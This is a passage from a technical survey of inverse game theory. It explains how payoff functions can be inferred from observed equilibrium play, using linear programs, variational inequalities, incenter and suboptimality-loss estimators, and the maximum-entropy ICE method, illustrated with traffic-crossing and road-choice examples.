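Payments between players can show how much one player values another's action. Suppose the drivers always play (go, yield), and driver 2 can offer driver 1 money for a binding agreement that both will yield. With the original payoffs, measured in money, driver 2 would gain 4 and driver 1 would lose 1, so both would benefit from a payment between 1 and 4. With the shared payoff, both would lose 1 by yielding together, so driver 2 would have no reason to pay.

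An observer can get evidence without payments by checking whether players deviate jointly when they can. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma could make a binding agreement to cooperate but kept defecting. The observer could then reject the original payoffs, under which both would gain by cooperating, but the payoffs after the subtraction would still fit.

Economists test for a related property, Pareto efficiency, meaning that no available change would make one member of a group better off without making another worse off. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) gives a linear program that checks whether a group's responses to changing constraints are consistent with Pareto-efficient coordination. In Krishnamurthy's version, the observer may see only the group's total purchases and part of what each member bought. The data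 are consistent with such coordination if the total can be divided among the members so that each member's purchases pass Afriat's test.

Passing the group test is weak evidence of coordination. If the observer sees everything each member bought, the group passes as long as each member passes Afriat's test separately, and independent shoppers with their own budgets would pass too. The group test assumes that members care only about their own purchases, so it leaves out the effects on others that distinguish shared goals from separate ones.

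## Choosing one payoff function when many fit, or none does

Some tasks, such as predicting how drivers will respond to a new traffic signal, need a single payoff function. But observed play is usually consistent with many payoff functions, and noisy observations may be consistent with none. The planner then needs a rule for choosing among the functions that fit or, if none does, for deciding which comes closest.

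### Objectives on the linear program

The simplest rule for choosing a payoff function is to add an objective to the linear program. In the correlated equilibrium at the crossing, each joint action other than (go, go) occurs a third of the time, and driver 1's gains satisfy $0 \le g \le h$. Play doesn't determine the scale of the payoffs, so the rule only has to set the ratio $g/h$, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

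A sparsity rule selects payoffs with as few non-zero numbers as possible. Minimizing the sum of their absolute values is a common substitute, because it keeps the program linear. With $h = 1$ as the normalization, this gives $g = 0$, which describes a driver who doesn't care about going first. With $g + h = 1$ instead, the sum is the same everywhere in the wedge, so minimizing it doesn't narrow the choice.

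Kuleshov and Schrijvers maximise the entropy of the payoffs, not of the players' behaviour. When $g$ and $h$ sum to one, this gives $g = h = 1/2$. A third rule makes the smaller of the two inequalities' margins as large as possible. With $h = 1$, the margins are $g$ and $1 - g$, so this rule gives $g = 1/2$.

| Rule | Normalization | $g/h$ | Collisions if the signals fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of absolute values | $h = 1$ | 0 | 0% |
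| Greatest entropy | $g + h = 1$ | 1 | 25% |
| Most room to spare | $h = 1$ | 0.5 | 11% |
| Incenter (explained below) | None needed | 0.41 | 9% |

The last column assumes that without signals both drivers would settle on the mixed equilibrium, in which each goes with probability $g/(g+h)$. All four rules use the same observations, but their predictions range from no collisions to a collision in one in four crossings.

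The third rule happens to return the true ratio. But drivers with $g = 1$ and $h = 10$ could follow the same signals, and the rule would still return 0.5. Any rule gives the same answer no matter which payoffs in the consistent set are the true ones.

### Equilibrium as a variational inequality

Many applications involve players who choose a quantity, such as a price, from a continuous range. Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2013), in *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium using Inverse Optimization*, express equilibrium in such games as a variational inequality. This is the problem of finding a point $x^*$ in a feasible set such that

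$$F(x^*)^\top (x - x^*) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every feasible } x,$$

where $F$ is a known function that attaches a vector to each point. In a game, $x$ lists everyone's actions, and entry $i$ of $F$ is minus the slope of player $i$'s payoff in its own action:

$$F_i(x) = -\frac{\partial u_i(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The inequality then means that, to first order at $x^*$, no player could gain by moving within its range. If each payoff is concave in the player's own action and each range is convex, its solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria.

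If a firm charges a price strictly inside its allowed range, the slope of its payoff with respect to that price must be zero, since otherwise it would gain by raising or lowering the price. At a legal price cap, the slope may be positive, because the firm would like to charge more but can't. The variational inequality covers both cases, whereas methods that set every slope to zero would misrepresent the firm at the cap.

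In the inverse problem, the observer knows the actions $\hat x^j$ and the feasible set in each observation $j$ and has to find $F$. Bertsimas and colleagues let each observation violate the inequality by some amount $\varepsilon_j$ and make these violations as small as possible:

$$\min_{F,\,\varepsilon}\ \|\varepsilon\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(\hat x^j)^\top (x - \hat x^j) \ge -\varepsilon_j \ \text{ for every feasible } x \text{ and every } j.$$

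Suppose a firm charges 0.30 under a price cap of 0.45, and a candidate payoff function has a slope of 0.2 at the price charged. The firm could raise its price by 0.15, so the violation is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. The problem always has a solution if the observer sets no upper limit on the violations.

Each observation gives infinitely many inequalities, one for every feasible $x$. When linear constraints define the feasible set, finding the largest violation for a given $F$ is a linear program. Its dual, a companion program with the same optimal value, lets the observer replace the infinitely many inequalities with a few inequalities and some extra unknowns. If $F$ is also linear in the unknown parameters, as it is when demand is linear in prices, the whole problem can be a linear program. With the logit model of demand, which is common in economics, the problem becomes nonconvex.

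The observer still needs a rule for ties. When $F$ has a fixed list of parameters, Bertsimas and colleagues suggest choosing the values with the smallest sum of squares. They also describe a version that assumes no formula for $F$ and looks for the smoothest function that approximately fits. The observer chooses the measure of smoothness, called a kernel, and one common kernel penalizes rapid oscillation. Although there are infinitely many candidate functions, the best one is always a weighted sum of simple functions, one for each observation, so a convex quadratic program can find it.

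### What the guarantee covers

Bertsimas and colleagues prove that a model which explains the old data well will usually explain new data too. Suppose the $N$ observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, the fitting problem is convex in its $d$ parameters, and the observer minimizes the largest violation, whose value is $z$. Then with probability at least $1 - \beta$, at least a share $1 - \alpha$ of new observations will have violations no greater than $z$, where

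$$\beta = \sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{N}{i} \alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{N-i}.$$

With five parameters, 100 observations and $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta$ is about 0.06. Fewer parameters make $\beta$ smaller, so the paper recommends penalizing the sum of their absolute values. Sparsity improves the guarantee about new data even if the true payoffs aren't sparse.

All-zero payoffs would meet this guarantee perfectly but predict nothing. A second theorem therefore assumes that $F$ is strongly monotone, meaning that for some $\gamma > 0$

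$$(F(x) - F(y))^\top (x - y) \ge \gamma \|x - y\|^2 \quad \text{for all feasible } x, y.$$

Such a game has at most one equilibrium. An observation with a violation of at most $z$ lies within $\sqrt{z/\gamma}$ of the model's predicted equilibrium. If $z = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 1$, the prediction is off by at most 0.1.

Their first experiment simulated 250 pairs of prices for two firms and recorded the economic conditions behind each pair without error. They recovered each firm's marginal revenue exactly when they assumed the correct formula for demand, but assuming only smoothness gave a different function that fitted every observation just as well. They then computed the highest and lowest values that any function consistent with the data could take at each price, and found a wide band. All the functions crossed zero at the same price, because equilibrium shows only that a firm doesn't want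 to change its price. More observations would not necessarily narrow the band.

A second experiment hid part of each firm's information and fitted a formula that could not be right. Using 20 observations for the final fit, the researchers expected with 90 per cent confidence that at most 21 per cent of new observations would exceed the largest violation in the data. Of 200 new observations, 2.5 per cent did. Average errors in predicted prices were −0.002 and 0.02 for the two firms, with standard deviations of about 0.05. The smooth version reproduced the data about as well, but its $F$ was not monotone and the fitted game had several equilibria, so it was unclear which to use as a prediction.

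The third experiment used a standard model of the Sioux Falls road network, with 24 junctions and 76 links. The researchers estimated how travel time rises with congestion from 40 simulated observations, adding errors of up to 10 per cent to the flows and travel demand. Predicted flows were off by about 5.5 per cent on average, and the band of alternative functions was narrow. The data determined much more of the congestion function than of the firms' revenue, probably because the same congestion function applied to every road and the roads had different levels of traffic.

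### The centre of the consistent set

When several parameter vectors fit exactly, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach*, choose the incenter, the vector farthest from the boundary of the set that fits. They assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features, so every equilibrium inequality has the form $c^\top \theta \ge 0$, where $\theta$ contains the weights and the data determine $c$. Multiplying $\theta$ by a positive number doesn't change which inequalities hold, so they measure distance as an angle. The incenter is therefore the direction whose smallest angle to the boundary is as large as possible.

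To find it, they solve

$$\min_\theta\ \|\theta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad c^\top \theta \ge \|c\| \ \text{ for every inequality } c.$$

Each constraint keeps $\theta$ at least one unit from a boundary. The shortest vector that satisfies all of them is the farthest from the boundaries relative to its length, so it makes the largest angle with them. For the wedge, the constraints are $g \ge 1$ and $h - g \ge \sqrt 2$. The shortest solution is $g = 1$ and $h = 1 + \sqrt 2$, or about 2.41, which gives the ratio of 0.41 in the table.

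This choice is robust to errors in the data, which can tilt any boundary by up to that angle before the chosen payoffs stop fitting. In the wedge, it also minimizes the largest possible error, which is 22.5 degrees. With more parameters, these two aims can conflict, because the incenter of a long, tapering set lies near the thick end and may be far from payoffs at the thin end.

Angles also depend on the units the observer uses for the parameters. Suppose we record $k = h/10$ instead of $h$. The wedge becomes $0 \le g \le 10k$, and its incenter is $g = 0.905k$. In the original units, $g/h$ is now 0.09 instead of 0.41, although the play and the consistent set are the same.

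The exact method requires the consistent set to have an interior. The mixed equilibrium at the crossing gives the line $h = 2g$, which has no interior. The same problem arises whenever a firm chooses a price strictly inside its range, because the slope of its payoff must be exactly zero there, which is an equation. Cui and colleagues also offer a relaxed version that lets observations fall short of their constraints. It minimizes the average shortfall plus a penalty on the size of the parameters, so it returns an answer even when no payoffs fit. They can also require $F$ to be monotone, which adds an assumption about the game.

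The incenter method was tested on simulated games between two firms competing on price and among three firms competing on quantity, with 50 games of each kind and 500 observations to fit each game. The version that assumed monotonicity did best, with an average distance between the normalized true and estimated parameters of 0.663 in the price games and 0.562 in the quantity games. The lowest errors among the competing methods, which included the approach of Bertsimas and colleagues, were 0.979 and 1.089. The incenter method also beat its competitors without the monotonicity assumption, so that assumption doesn't account for the whole improvement.

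These errors are still large. For vectors of length one, a distance of 0.663 corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees. In the quantity games, predicted outputs were off by 1.245 on average, compared with 3.203 for the best competing method. At average parameter values each firm would produce about 2.7 units, so an error of 1.245 is over a quarter of the output vector's length.

For the Sioux Falls network, Cui and colleagues compared their method only with random guesses, and it did better. They left out the method of Bertsimas and colleagues because they considered it intractable. Bertsimas and colleagues had used that method on the same network, but they estimated one congestion function for all roads, whereas Cui and colleagues estimated two parameters for each road.

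### Payoffs against deviations

The gradient method of Goktas and colleagues, mentioned earlier as an alternative to linear programming, also returns a single answer. If $x^\dagger$ is the observed play and $y_i$ a deviation by player $i$, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_y\ \sum_i \left[ u_i(y_i, x^\dagger_{-i}; \theta) - u_i(x^\dagger; \theta) \right].$$

The observer doesn't have to know the true payoffs, but at every step of the search the method must be able to compute, for any candidate $\theta$, what each player would get from the observed play and from a deviation, and how these amounts change with $\theta$ and $y$. A formula gives exact values. If only a simulator is available, the values are noisy and the guarantee is much weaker. For games in which current actions affect later situations, the number of steps given by the theorem grows as $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$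 for exact payoffs in simpler games.

Every payoff function in the consistent set has a total regret of zero, so the minimization doesn't distinguish between them. The starting point therefore acts as an unstated selection rule. Suppose we reduce driver 1's largest regret in the correlated equilibrium by taking small downhill steps. A search that starts at $g = 2$, $h = 1$ moves toward the edge of the wedge at $g = h = 1.5$. One that starts at $g = -1$, $h = 2$ moves toward $g = 0$, $h = 2$, and one that starts inside the wedge stays where it is.

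Their experiments show that a good fit can reveal little about the parameters. They simulated 500 instances of each of several economic games and checked how often the algorithm recovered the true values. In three of the games, sellers set prices and buyers spend fixed budgets on the goods. Buyers with linear preferences treat goods as substitutes, those with Cobb–Douglas preferences spend a fixed share of their budget on each good, and those with Leontief preferences want goods in fixed proportions.

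| Game | Unknown parameters | True values recovered | Average total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear buyers | Budgets | 100% | 0.0018 |
| Linear buyers | Budgets and preferences | 12% | 0.0119 |
| Cobb–Douglas buyers | Budgets and preferences | 99.6% | 0.0004 |
| Leontief buyers | Budgets | 36.8% | 0.2240 |
| Leontief buyers | Budgets and preferences | 1% | 0.1949 |
| Two firms choosing quantities | Payoff parameters | 95.2% | 0.0000 |
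| Two firms choosing prices | Payoff parameters | 78% | 0.0011 |

For linear buyers with unknown budgets and preferences, the estimated payoffs left an average regret of about 0.01 but were wrong in 88 per cent of games. The search was harder for Leontief buyers, whose payoffs have kinks where gradients don't exist, and it left much more regret. Their low recovery rates therefore partly reflect the harder search.

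Goktas and colleagues also fitted a market model to hourly electricity prices in Spain. They looked for parameters and an equilibrium that together would reproduce the recorded prices and demand on average. The model's mean squared error in predicting later prices was half that of ARIMA, a standard method that forecasts a series from its own past. By the paper's dates, 2018 is in both the final training data and the test period, so the test wasn't entirely on new data. Even on entirely new data, better forecasts wouldn't show that the estimated payoffs are those of real consumers.

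### Noisy and contradictory observations

Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan use the same sum of gains in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, but average it over many observations that may be noisy or contradict one another. For observation $j$, the suboptimality loss is

$$\ell_{\text{sub}}(\theta; \hat x^j) = \sum_i \max_{x_i} \left[ u_i(x_i, \hat x^j_{-i}; \theta) - u_i(\hat x^j; \theta) \right].$$

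The loss is zero exactly when the observed actions are an equilibrium under $\theta$. Otherwise, it is the sum of the most each player could gain by deviating alone. If payoffs are linear in $\theta$, the loss is a sum of maximums of linear functions and therefore convex. The observer can evaluate it by finding each player's best response to the others' recorded actions, without computing an equilibrium.

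Contradictory observations raise the lowest achievable loss but don't leave the problem without an answer. Recall the observer who sees driver 1 go at a toll of 1.5 and yield at a toll of 0.5, while driver 2 yields both times. These choices require both $g \ge 1.5$ and $g \le 0.5$. Driver 1's average loss is

$$\tfrac12 \left[ \max(0,\, 1.5 - g) + \max(0,\, g - 0.5) \right].$$

The loss is 0.5 for every $g$ between 0.5 and 1.5, so the observer still needs a rule for ties. If the first choice occurs twice as often as the second, the loss is lowest at $g = 1.5$. The more frequent choice then determines $g$, and the second choice counts as a mistake of size 1.

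In this example, minimizing the violation of the variational inequality would give the same answer. The two losses are equal whenever a player's payoff is linear in its own action. This includes every finite game with mixed strategies, because a player's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities.

The suboptimality loss and the variational inequality violation differ when payoffs curve. Suppose a firm can produce between 0 and 2 units and its payoff is $q - q^2/2$, so its best output is 1. The observer records 0.9. The slope there is 0.1 and the firm could increase output by up to 1.1, so the violation is 0.11. The firm would gain only 0.005 by producing 1 unit. A straight payoff function, $0.1q$, has the same slope at 0.9 and therefore the same violation, but the firm would gain 0.11 by producing 2 units. Only the suboptimality loss favours the curved payoff function.

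Noise can make variational-inequality methods produce degenerate estimates. When recorded outputs scatter around the optimum, the true payoff function slopes upward at some of them and downward at others. A fit that minimizes violations of the optimality conditions can reduce them all by making payoffs almost flat, but then almost any output is nearly optimal and the model predicts very little. The suboptimality loss penalizes payoffs that lose their curvature but keep some slope, because the firm would then gain by moving far from its recorded output.

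Feik and colleagues prove that

$$\left(\mu - \tfrac{L}{2}\right) \ell_{\text{pred}} \;\le\; \ell_{\text{sub}} \;\le\; \ell_{\text{VI}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the squared distance from the observed actions to the nearest equilibrium the model predicts, and $\ell_{\text{VI}}$ is the violation of the variational inequality. The number $\mu$ measures how strongly monotone the game is, and $L$ limits how fast a payoff's slope can change with the player's own action. In the example of the curved payoff, both are 1, and the three terms are 0.005, 0.005 and 0.11. If $\mu$ is greater than $L/2$, driving the suboptimality loss to zero also drives the prediction error to zero. Otherwise the lower bound says nothing.

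Their experiment had 20 firms selling in seven markets, though each firm could sell in only some of them. As total supply in a market rose, the price a firm received there fell by an amount that differed between firms. Observable conditions also shifted demand. The researchers simulated 50 such games and added noise to the equilibrium outputs. They then estimated demand and costs from 20 observations per game and predicted equilibrium outputs under 50 new sets of conditions. They measured the errors in these predictions and in the estimated parameters.

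With almost no noise, both methods predicted nearly perfectly. Once the noise exceeded about 5 per cent of the size of the outputs, the prediction error of the variational-inequality method rose sharply, while that of the suboptimality method rose much more slowly. The variational-inequality method's estimate of $\mu$ collapsed at about the same noise level. With high noise, more observations made the variational-inequality method worse but improved the suboptimality method.

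The new loss still needs a good normalization. The researchers suggest requiring the parameters to be non-negative and sum to one, but flat payoffs can meet this condition in their model. If each firm's unit cost equals the highest price in its market and all other parameters are close to zero, profits are almost zero at every output, and so are both losses. The results therefore also depend on how the observer restricts the parameters. The experiment doesn't show how well the method works when the model is wrong, because the researchers simulated all the data from the kind of model they fitted.

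### When the choice affects the conclusion

The main objection to selecting one payoff function is that readers may mistake the selection for evidence. In the pricing experiment of Bertsimas and colleagues, the correct formula for demand gave a unique answer and a perfect fit. An economist could have used that answer to claim how fast marginal revenue falls, but many other functions fitted just as well and implied different slopes. The formula determined the slope, and the data could not have corrected an error in it. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* avoids the problem by measuring the whole set of consistent payoff functions and testing its properties without choosing one.

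Bertsimas and colleagues reply that they need one model to make predictions, and they claim only that it predicts well, not that it describes reality. Feik and colleagues similarly note that a model with wrong parameters can still predict perfectly. This is a good defence when new observations come from the same source as the old ones, as the guarantees require. It is weaker for design, because a new toll or signal changes the game and may make the players' behaviour depend on payoffs that earlier play never revealed.

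An observer can check whether the choice matters by computing the answer they need for every consistent payoff function. At the crossing, each joint action other than (go, go) currently occurs a third of the time. Suppose a planner wants to reprogram the signals so that both drivers yield 25 per cent of the time and each goes alone 37.5 per cent of the time. A driver told to yield would obey if $0.375h \ge 0.25g$. Every payoff function in the wedge satisfies this, so the planner can rely on drivers to obey that signal without choosing among the functions.

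Under another plan, both drivers yield 40 per cent of the time and each goes alone 30 per cent of the time. Drivers would obey only if $0.3h \ge 0.4g$. The greatest-entropy rule, with $g = h$, wrongly predicts that they would disobey, while the other three rules in the table correctly predict that they would obey. The planner can't tell from the observed play which prediction is right. If the drivers go alone equally often and never go together, the data guarantee obedience only if they yield together at most a third of the time, which is their current rate.

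## Predicting play by maximum entropy

An observer who only needs to predict play doesn't have to choose a payoff function. Waugh and colleagues look for distributions over joint actions that would be acceptable whatever the players' payoffs are, and choose the one with the highest entropy. They don't require the observed play to be an equilibrium, so their method gives an answer even when the players make mistakes.

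### No more regret than observed

The observer starts with a list of $K$ features that might matter to the players, such as travel time and fuel for drivers. If $\phi_i(a)$ lists the features of joint action $a$ for player $i$, that player's payoff is

$$u_i(a) = w \cdot \phi_i(a).$$

The observer knows the features but not the weights $w$. All players share the same weights, unless the observer gives each player its own set of features.

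If a player applies a deviation $f$, the features it experiences change. Let $\rho_f(p)$ be the average change when the others follow the distribution $p$. The expected regret for $f$ is then $w \cdot \rho_f(p)$, where the weights $w$ describe what the player wants. We can calculate $\rho_f(p)$ from observed play without knowing $w$.

Let $p$ be the observed distribution and $\hat p$ the prediction. Waugh and colleagues require that

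$$\max_f\; w\cdot\rho_f(\hat p) \;\le\; \max_f\; w\cdot\rho_f(p) \qquad \text{for every } w.$$

They call this condition strong rationality. Under every payoff function that the features allow, including the true one, the predicted play must have no more regret than the observed play. If no player could have gained more than 0.1 by deviating from the observed play, no player could gain more than 0.1 by deviating from the predicted play either. The observer can rely on this without learning the weights.

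A weaker condition would be risky because it could allow the prediction to have more regret than the observed play under some $w$. Those weights could be the true ones, and players who prefer less regret would then reject the predicted behaviour.

The deviations are usually switches from one action to another. A rule that replaces several actions at once can gain at most $m$ times as much as the best switch, where $m$ is the largest number of actions any player has. For two-player constant-sum games, the observer can use fixed deviations instead. With these, if the observed play is a Nash equilibrium to within 0.1, the players' separate strategies in the prediction form a Nash equilibrium to within 0.2.

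### The inverse correlated equilibrium polytope

Strong rationality is hard to impose directly. A program is nonconvex if both the payoffs and the distribution are unknown. The condition is linear in the predicted probabilities for any fixed $w$, but there are infinitely many values of $w$ to check.

Waugh and colleagues replace all these conditions with a finite list. For each deviation $f$, the predicted change in features must be a weighted average of the observed changes:

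$$\rho_f(\hat p) = \sum_g \eta_f(g)\,\rho_g(p), \qquad \eta_f(g) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_g \eta_f(g) = 1.$$

The unknowns are $\hat p$ and the averaging weights $\eta_f(g)$, and every condition is linear in them. The distributions that satisfy these conditions form the inverse correlated equilibrium polytope, or ICE polytope. The observed distribution always belongs to it, because each deviation can be matched with itself.

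To see why the two conditions are equivalent, fix one deviation $f$ and let $b = \rho_f(\hat p)$. If $b$ is an average of the observed vectors $\rho_g(p)$, then for every $w$, the number $w \cdot b$ is the same average of the numbers $w \cdot \rho_g(p)$, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

Now suppose $b$ is not such an average. It then lies outside the convex set of possible averages, so some flat surface separates it from that set. If $w$ is perpendicular to that surface and points towards $b$, then $w \cdot b$ is greater than every $w \cdot \rho_g(p)$, so the prediction would have too much regret under that $w$. Waugh and colleagues prove the same step by linear programming duality.

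An observer who knows more about the weights can use a larger polytope. For example, if the observer knows that every weight is non-negative, each equation becomes an inequality, and the predicted change in features can be less than or equal to the average.

### Two drivers choosing between two roads

Suppose two drivers each choose road 1 or road 2, and the only feature is minus the number of cars on the driver's own road. The weight on this feature is positive if drivers dislike sharing a road and negative if they enjoy it. The observer sees (1, 2) with probability 0.6, (2, 1) with probability 0.2, and (1, 1) and (2, 2) with probability 0.1 each.

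Consider driver 1 switching from road 1 to road 2. If driver 2 is on road 2, the switch adds a car to driver 1's road, so the feature falls by 1. If driver 2 is on road 1, the feature rises by 1. The average change is −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5. There are four such switches:

| Switch | Observed change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1, road 1 to 2 | −0.5 | $\hat p(1,1) - \hat p(1,2)$ |
| Driver 1, road 2 to 1 | −0.1 | $\hat p(2,2) - \hat p(2,1)$ |
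| Driver 2, road 1 to 2 | −0.1 | $\hat p(1,1) - \hat p(2,1)$ |
| Driver 2, road 2 to 1 | −0.5 | $\hat p(2,2) - \hat p(1,2)$ |

With a single feature, the possible averages are all the numbers between the smallest and largest observed change, so each predicted change must lie between −0.5 and −0.1. Many distributions satisfy these limits, and the one with the greatest entropy is as even as they allow. It assigns probability 0.3 to each joint action in which the drivers take different roads and 0.2 to each in which they share one, which makes all four predicted changes −0.1.

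If $w = 1$, the largest regret is −0.1 in both the observed and the predicted play, so every switch would make the driver worse off. If $w = -1$, the largest regret is 0.5 in the observed play and 0.1 in the prediction. The prediction passes in both cases. It also passes for other weights, because both regrets scale in proportion to the size of $w$.

But the prediction loses much of the information in the observed play. Driver 1 took road 1 on 70 per cent of occasions, while in the prediction each driver takes each road half the time. The drivers shared a road on 20 per cent of occasions, compared with 40 per cent in the prediction. Drivers who dislike sharing a road would be worse off under the predicted play, even though their regret would be no greater.

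The observer can retain more by adding requirements:

| Requirement | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed play, for comparison | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ICE polytope only | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average payoffs must also match | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Each switch must match its own observed change | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Matching average payoffs for every possible $w$ means matching the average features, here the average number of cars on a driver's road. This reproduces how often the drivers share a road, but not who takes which road. Matching every switch to itself, which Waugh and colleagues call regret matching, reproduces the observed distribution exactly in this example, but with a short record it would also reproduce chance variation.

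The prediction also depends on whether a switch from an action to itself counts as a deviation. Waugh and colleagues formally allow it, and their bound for more complicated rules relies on it. Such a switch always has zero regret, so including it would extend the interval to [−0.5, 0]. The prediction would then be 0.25 for each joint action, the same as with no observations.

### The worst-case guarantee

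Waugh and colleagues choose the distribution in the polytope with the greatest Shannon entropy,

$$H(\hat p) = -\sum_a \hat p(a) \log \hat p(a).$$

Their justification concerns log loss, a standard measure of prediction error. If joint action $a$ occurs, the log loss is $-\log_2 \hat p(a)$, so the loss is 2 bits if the prediction gave $a$ a probability of 1/4 and 1 bit if it gave $a$ a probability of 1/2. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, show that when the true distribution could be any member of a closed convex set, predicting the member with the greatest entropy minimizes the worst-case expected log loss.

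We can check this in the road example. Every distribution in the polytope puts the drivers on different roads at least 60 per cent of the time. The prediction loses 1.74 bits when they take different roads and 2.32 bits when they share one, so its expected loss is at most 0.6 × 1.74 + 0.4 × 2.32 = 1.97 bits. No other prediction can guarantee a smaller loss, because if the drivers followed the maximum-entropy distribution, the best prediction would be that distribution itself, and it would lose 1.97 bits on average.

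The guarantee is weak here because a uniform guess always loses exactly 2 bits. The prediction loses 1.85 bits on average against the observed distribution, while someone who knew that distribution exactly would lose 1.57.

The result holds only for log loss, and other measures of error lead to other definitions of entropy. Grünwald and Dawid neither recommend nor criticize the maximum-entropy principle, but they warn that worst-case reasoning has its own problems and that choosing distributions by entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating.

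### The dual problem and its weights

Maximizing entropy over the polytope is a convex problem, but it has one unknown for every joint action. Seven drivers and four routes give $4^7 = 16{,}384$ joint actions and 84 switches, and the switches add $84^2 = 7{,}056$ averaging weights.

Waugh and colleagues therefore solve the dual problem, which has a vector $\theta_f$ of $K$ weights for each deviation. With four features, this makes only 84 × 4 = 336 unknowns. If $r_f(a)$ is the change in features caused by deviation $f$ at joint action $a$, the dual problem is

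$$\min_\theta\; \sum_f \max_g\, \theta_f\cdot\rho_g(p) \;+\; \log Z(\theta), \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_a \exp\Big(-\sum_f \theta_f \cdot r_f(a)\Big).$$

Its optimal value equals the greatest entropy, and its solution gives the prediction:

$$\hat p(a) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\exp\Big(-\sum_f \theta_f \cdot r_f(a)\Big).$$

A joint action receives a low probability if the deviations from it would increase players' payoffs under the weights $\theta_f$. The formula resembles those for players who choose noisily, but its exponential comes from maximizing entropy, not from a model of how players make mistakes.

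The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Compute the prediction $\hat p$ from the current weights.
2. For each deviation $f$, find the observed deviation $g$ that has the most regret under $\theta_f$.
3. Adjust $\theta_f$ by a small step in the direction of $\rho_f(\hat p) - \rho_g(p)$.

In the road example, suppose all four weights are currently 0.05. The predicted probability is then 0.275 for each joint action in which the players take different roads and 0.225 for each in which they share one, so every predicted change is about −0.05. The observed deviation with the most regret has a change of −0.1, which is 0.05 lower, so the algorithm raises the weights until they reach about 0.101 and the predicted changes reach −0.1.

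The version in the 2011 paper multiplies the weights by a factor at each step instead of adding to them. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of deviations and features, but halving the permitted error quadruples the number of steps. In practice the observer can stop earlier, because comparing the dual value with the entropy of the current prediction shows how far that prediction is from optimal.

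These weights are not an estimate of the payoff function, because each deviation has its own vector, whereas the players have a single $w$. The vectors also may not be unique. In the road example, the prediction is the same whether all four weights are 0.101 or driver 1's two weights are both 0.203 and driver 2's are both zero. The zeros therefore don't imply that driver 2 doesn't care about company.

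Waugh and colleagues suggest that an observer who wants a single payoff function can average the vectors, weighting larger ones more heavily. In the example, the first solution gets twice the weight of the second. Both averages are positive, as they should be for drivers who prefer to avoid other drivers, but their sizes depend on an arbitrary choice between solutions. In the 2011 abstract, Waugh and colleagues promised to recover a reward function as well as predict behaviour, but in the abstract of the extended version they promise only prediction.

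ICE's constraints limit the prediction's regret to that of the observed play, however large it is. They don't select payoffs under which that regret is small. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues, who use ICE as a baseline, instead describe it as inferring payoffs that make observed play an approximate correlated equilibrium.

### How many observations are enough

The method uses the record of play only to estimate the average changes $\rho_f(p)$. The observer therefore doesn't need an accurate probability for every joint action. Waugh and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, a record of

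$$T \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2DK}{\delta}$$

joint actions is enough to estimate the largest regret to within $\varepsilon\Delta\|w\|_1$, for every $w$ at once. Here $D$ is the number of deviations, $\Delta$ is the most any single feature can change, and $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The extended version gives a number four times smaller, which would be valid only if the changes spanned a range of $\Delta$, but they can run from $-\Delta$ to $\Delta$.

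With 84 switches, four features, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires about 1,900 observations. Doubling the drivers from 7 to 14 would raise the number of joint actions from 16,384 to 268 million but require only about 140 more observations.

Rare actions also cause less trouble here than in estimating the set of consistent payoffs, where one yield in a thousand crossings could change the set abruptly. Changing one observation in a record of a thousand moves each average by at most $2\Delta/1000$.

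### Predicting a different game

The constraints concern features, not particular joint actions, so the observer can apply them to a game that nobody has played. For every $w$, the prediction for the new game must have no more regret than the observed play had in the old one. This assumes that the players value the features as before and have about as little regret in the new game.

Suppose the city opens a third road. There are now twelve switches, and each predicted change must still lie between −0.5 and −0.1. The maximum-entropy prediction gives a probability of about 0.144 to each of the six joint actions with different roads and 0.044 to each of the three with a shared road, so the drivers would share a road 13 per cent of the time.

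With a fourth road, no prediction satisfies the constraints. There would be twelve joint actions in which the drivers take different roads, and each would need a probability of at least 0.1, for an impossible total of 1.2. The drivers are as sensible as before, but they use each road less often, so switching away from any particular road matters less on average. Waugh and colleagues penalize violations of the constraints instead of forbidding them, which is equivalent to limiting the total size of the weights in the dual problem.

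### Tests on simulated and real players

The first test was a simulated routing game with seven drivers and four routes. Each driver recorded travel time, distance, fuel used and time spent stopped. The drivers mainly wanted to save time but cared slightly about fuel, and they played an approximate correlated equilibrium chosen to maximize their total payoff. Waugh and colleagues compared their method with three others:

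- smoothed frequencies of the recorded joint actions;
- logistic regression on the features of each joint action;
- a maximum-entropy method for single decision-makers, fitted to each driver separately.

The ICE method predicted best when observations were scarce, and came close to its best performance after only 16 observations. The recorded frequencies became more accurate than ICE only after about 10,000 observations. This was bound to happen eventually, because frequencies converge to the true distribution, while the ICE constraints don't reflect the drivers' preference for a high total payoff.

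The researchers then trained the method on this game and predicted play in four altered versions. Joint-action frequencies from the old game don't help predict play in a new one, so they compared the method only with logistic regression. Lower losses mean better predictions.

| Change to the game | Logistic regression | ICE |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| An eighth driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
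| Fuel matters more | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

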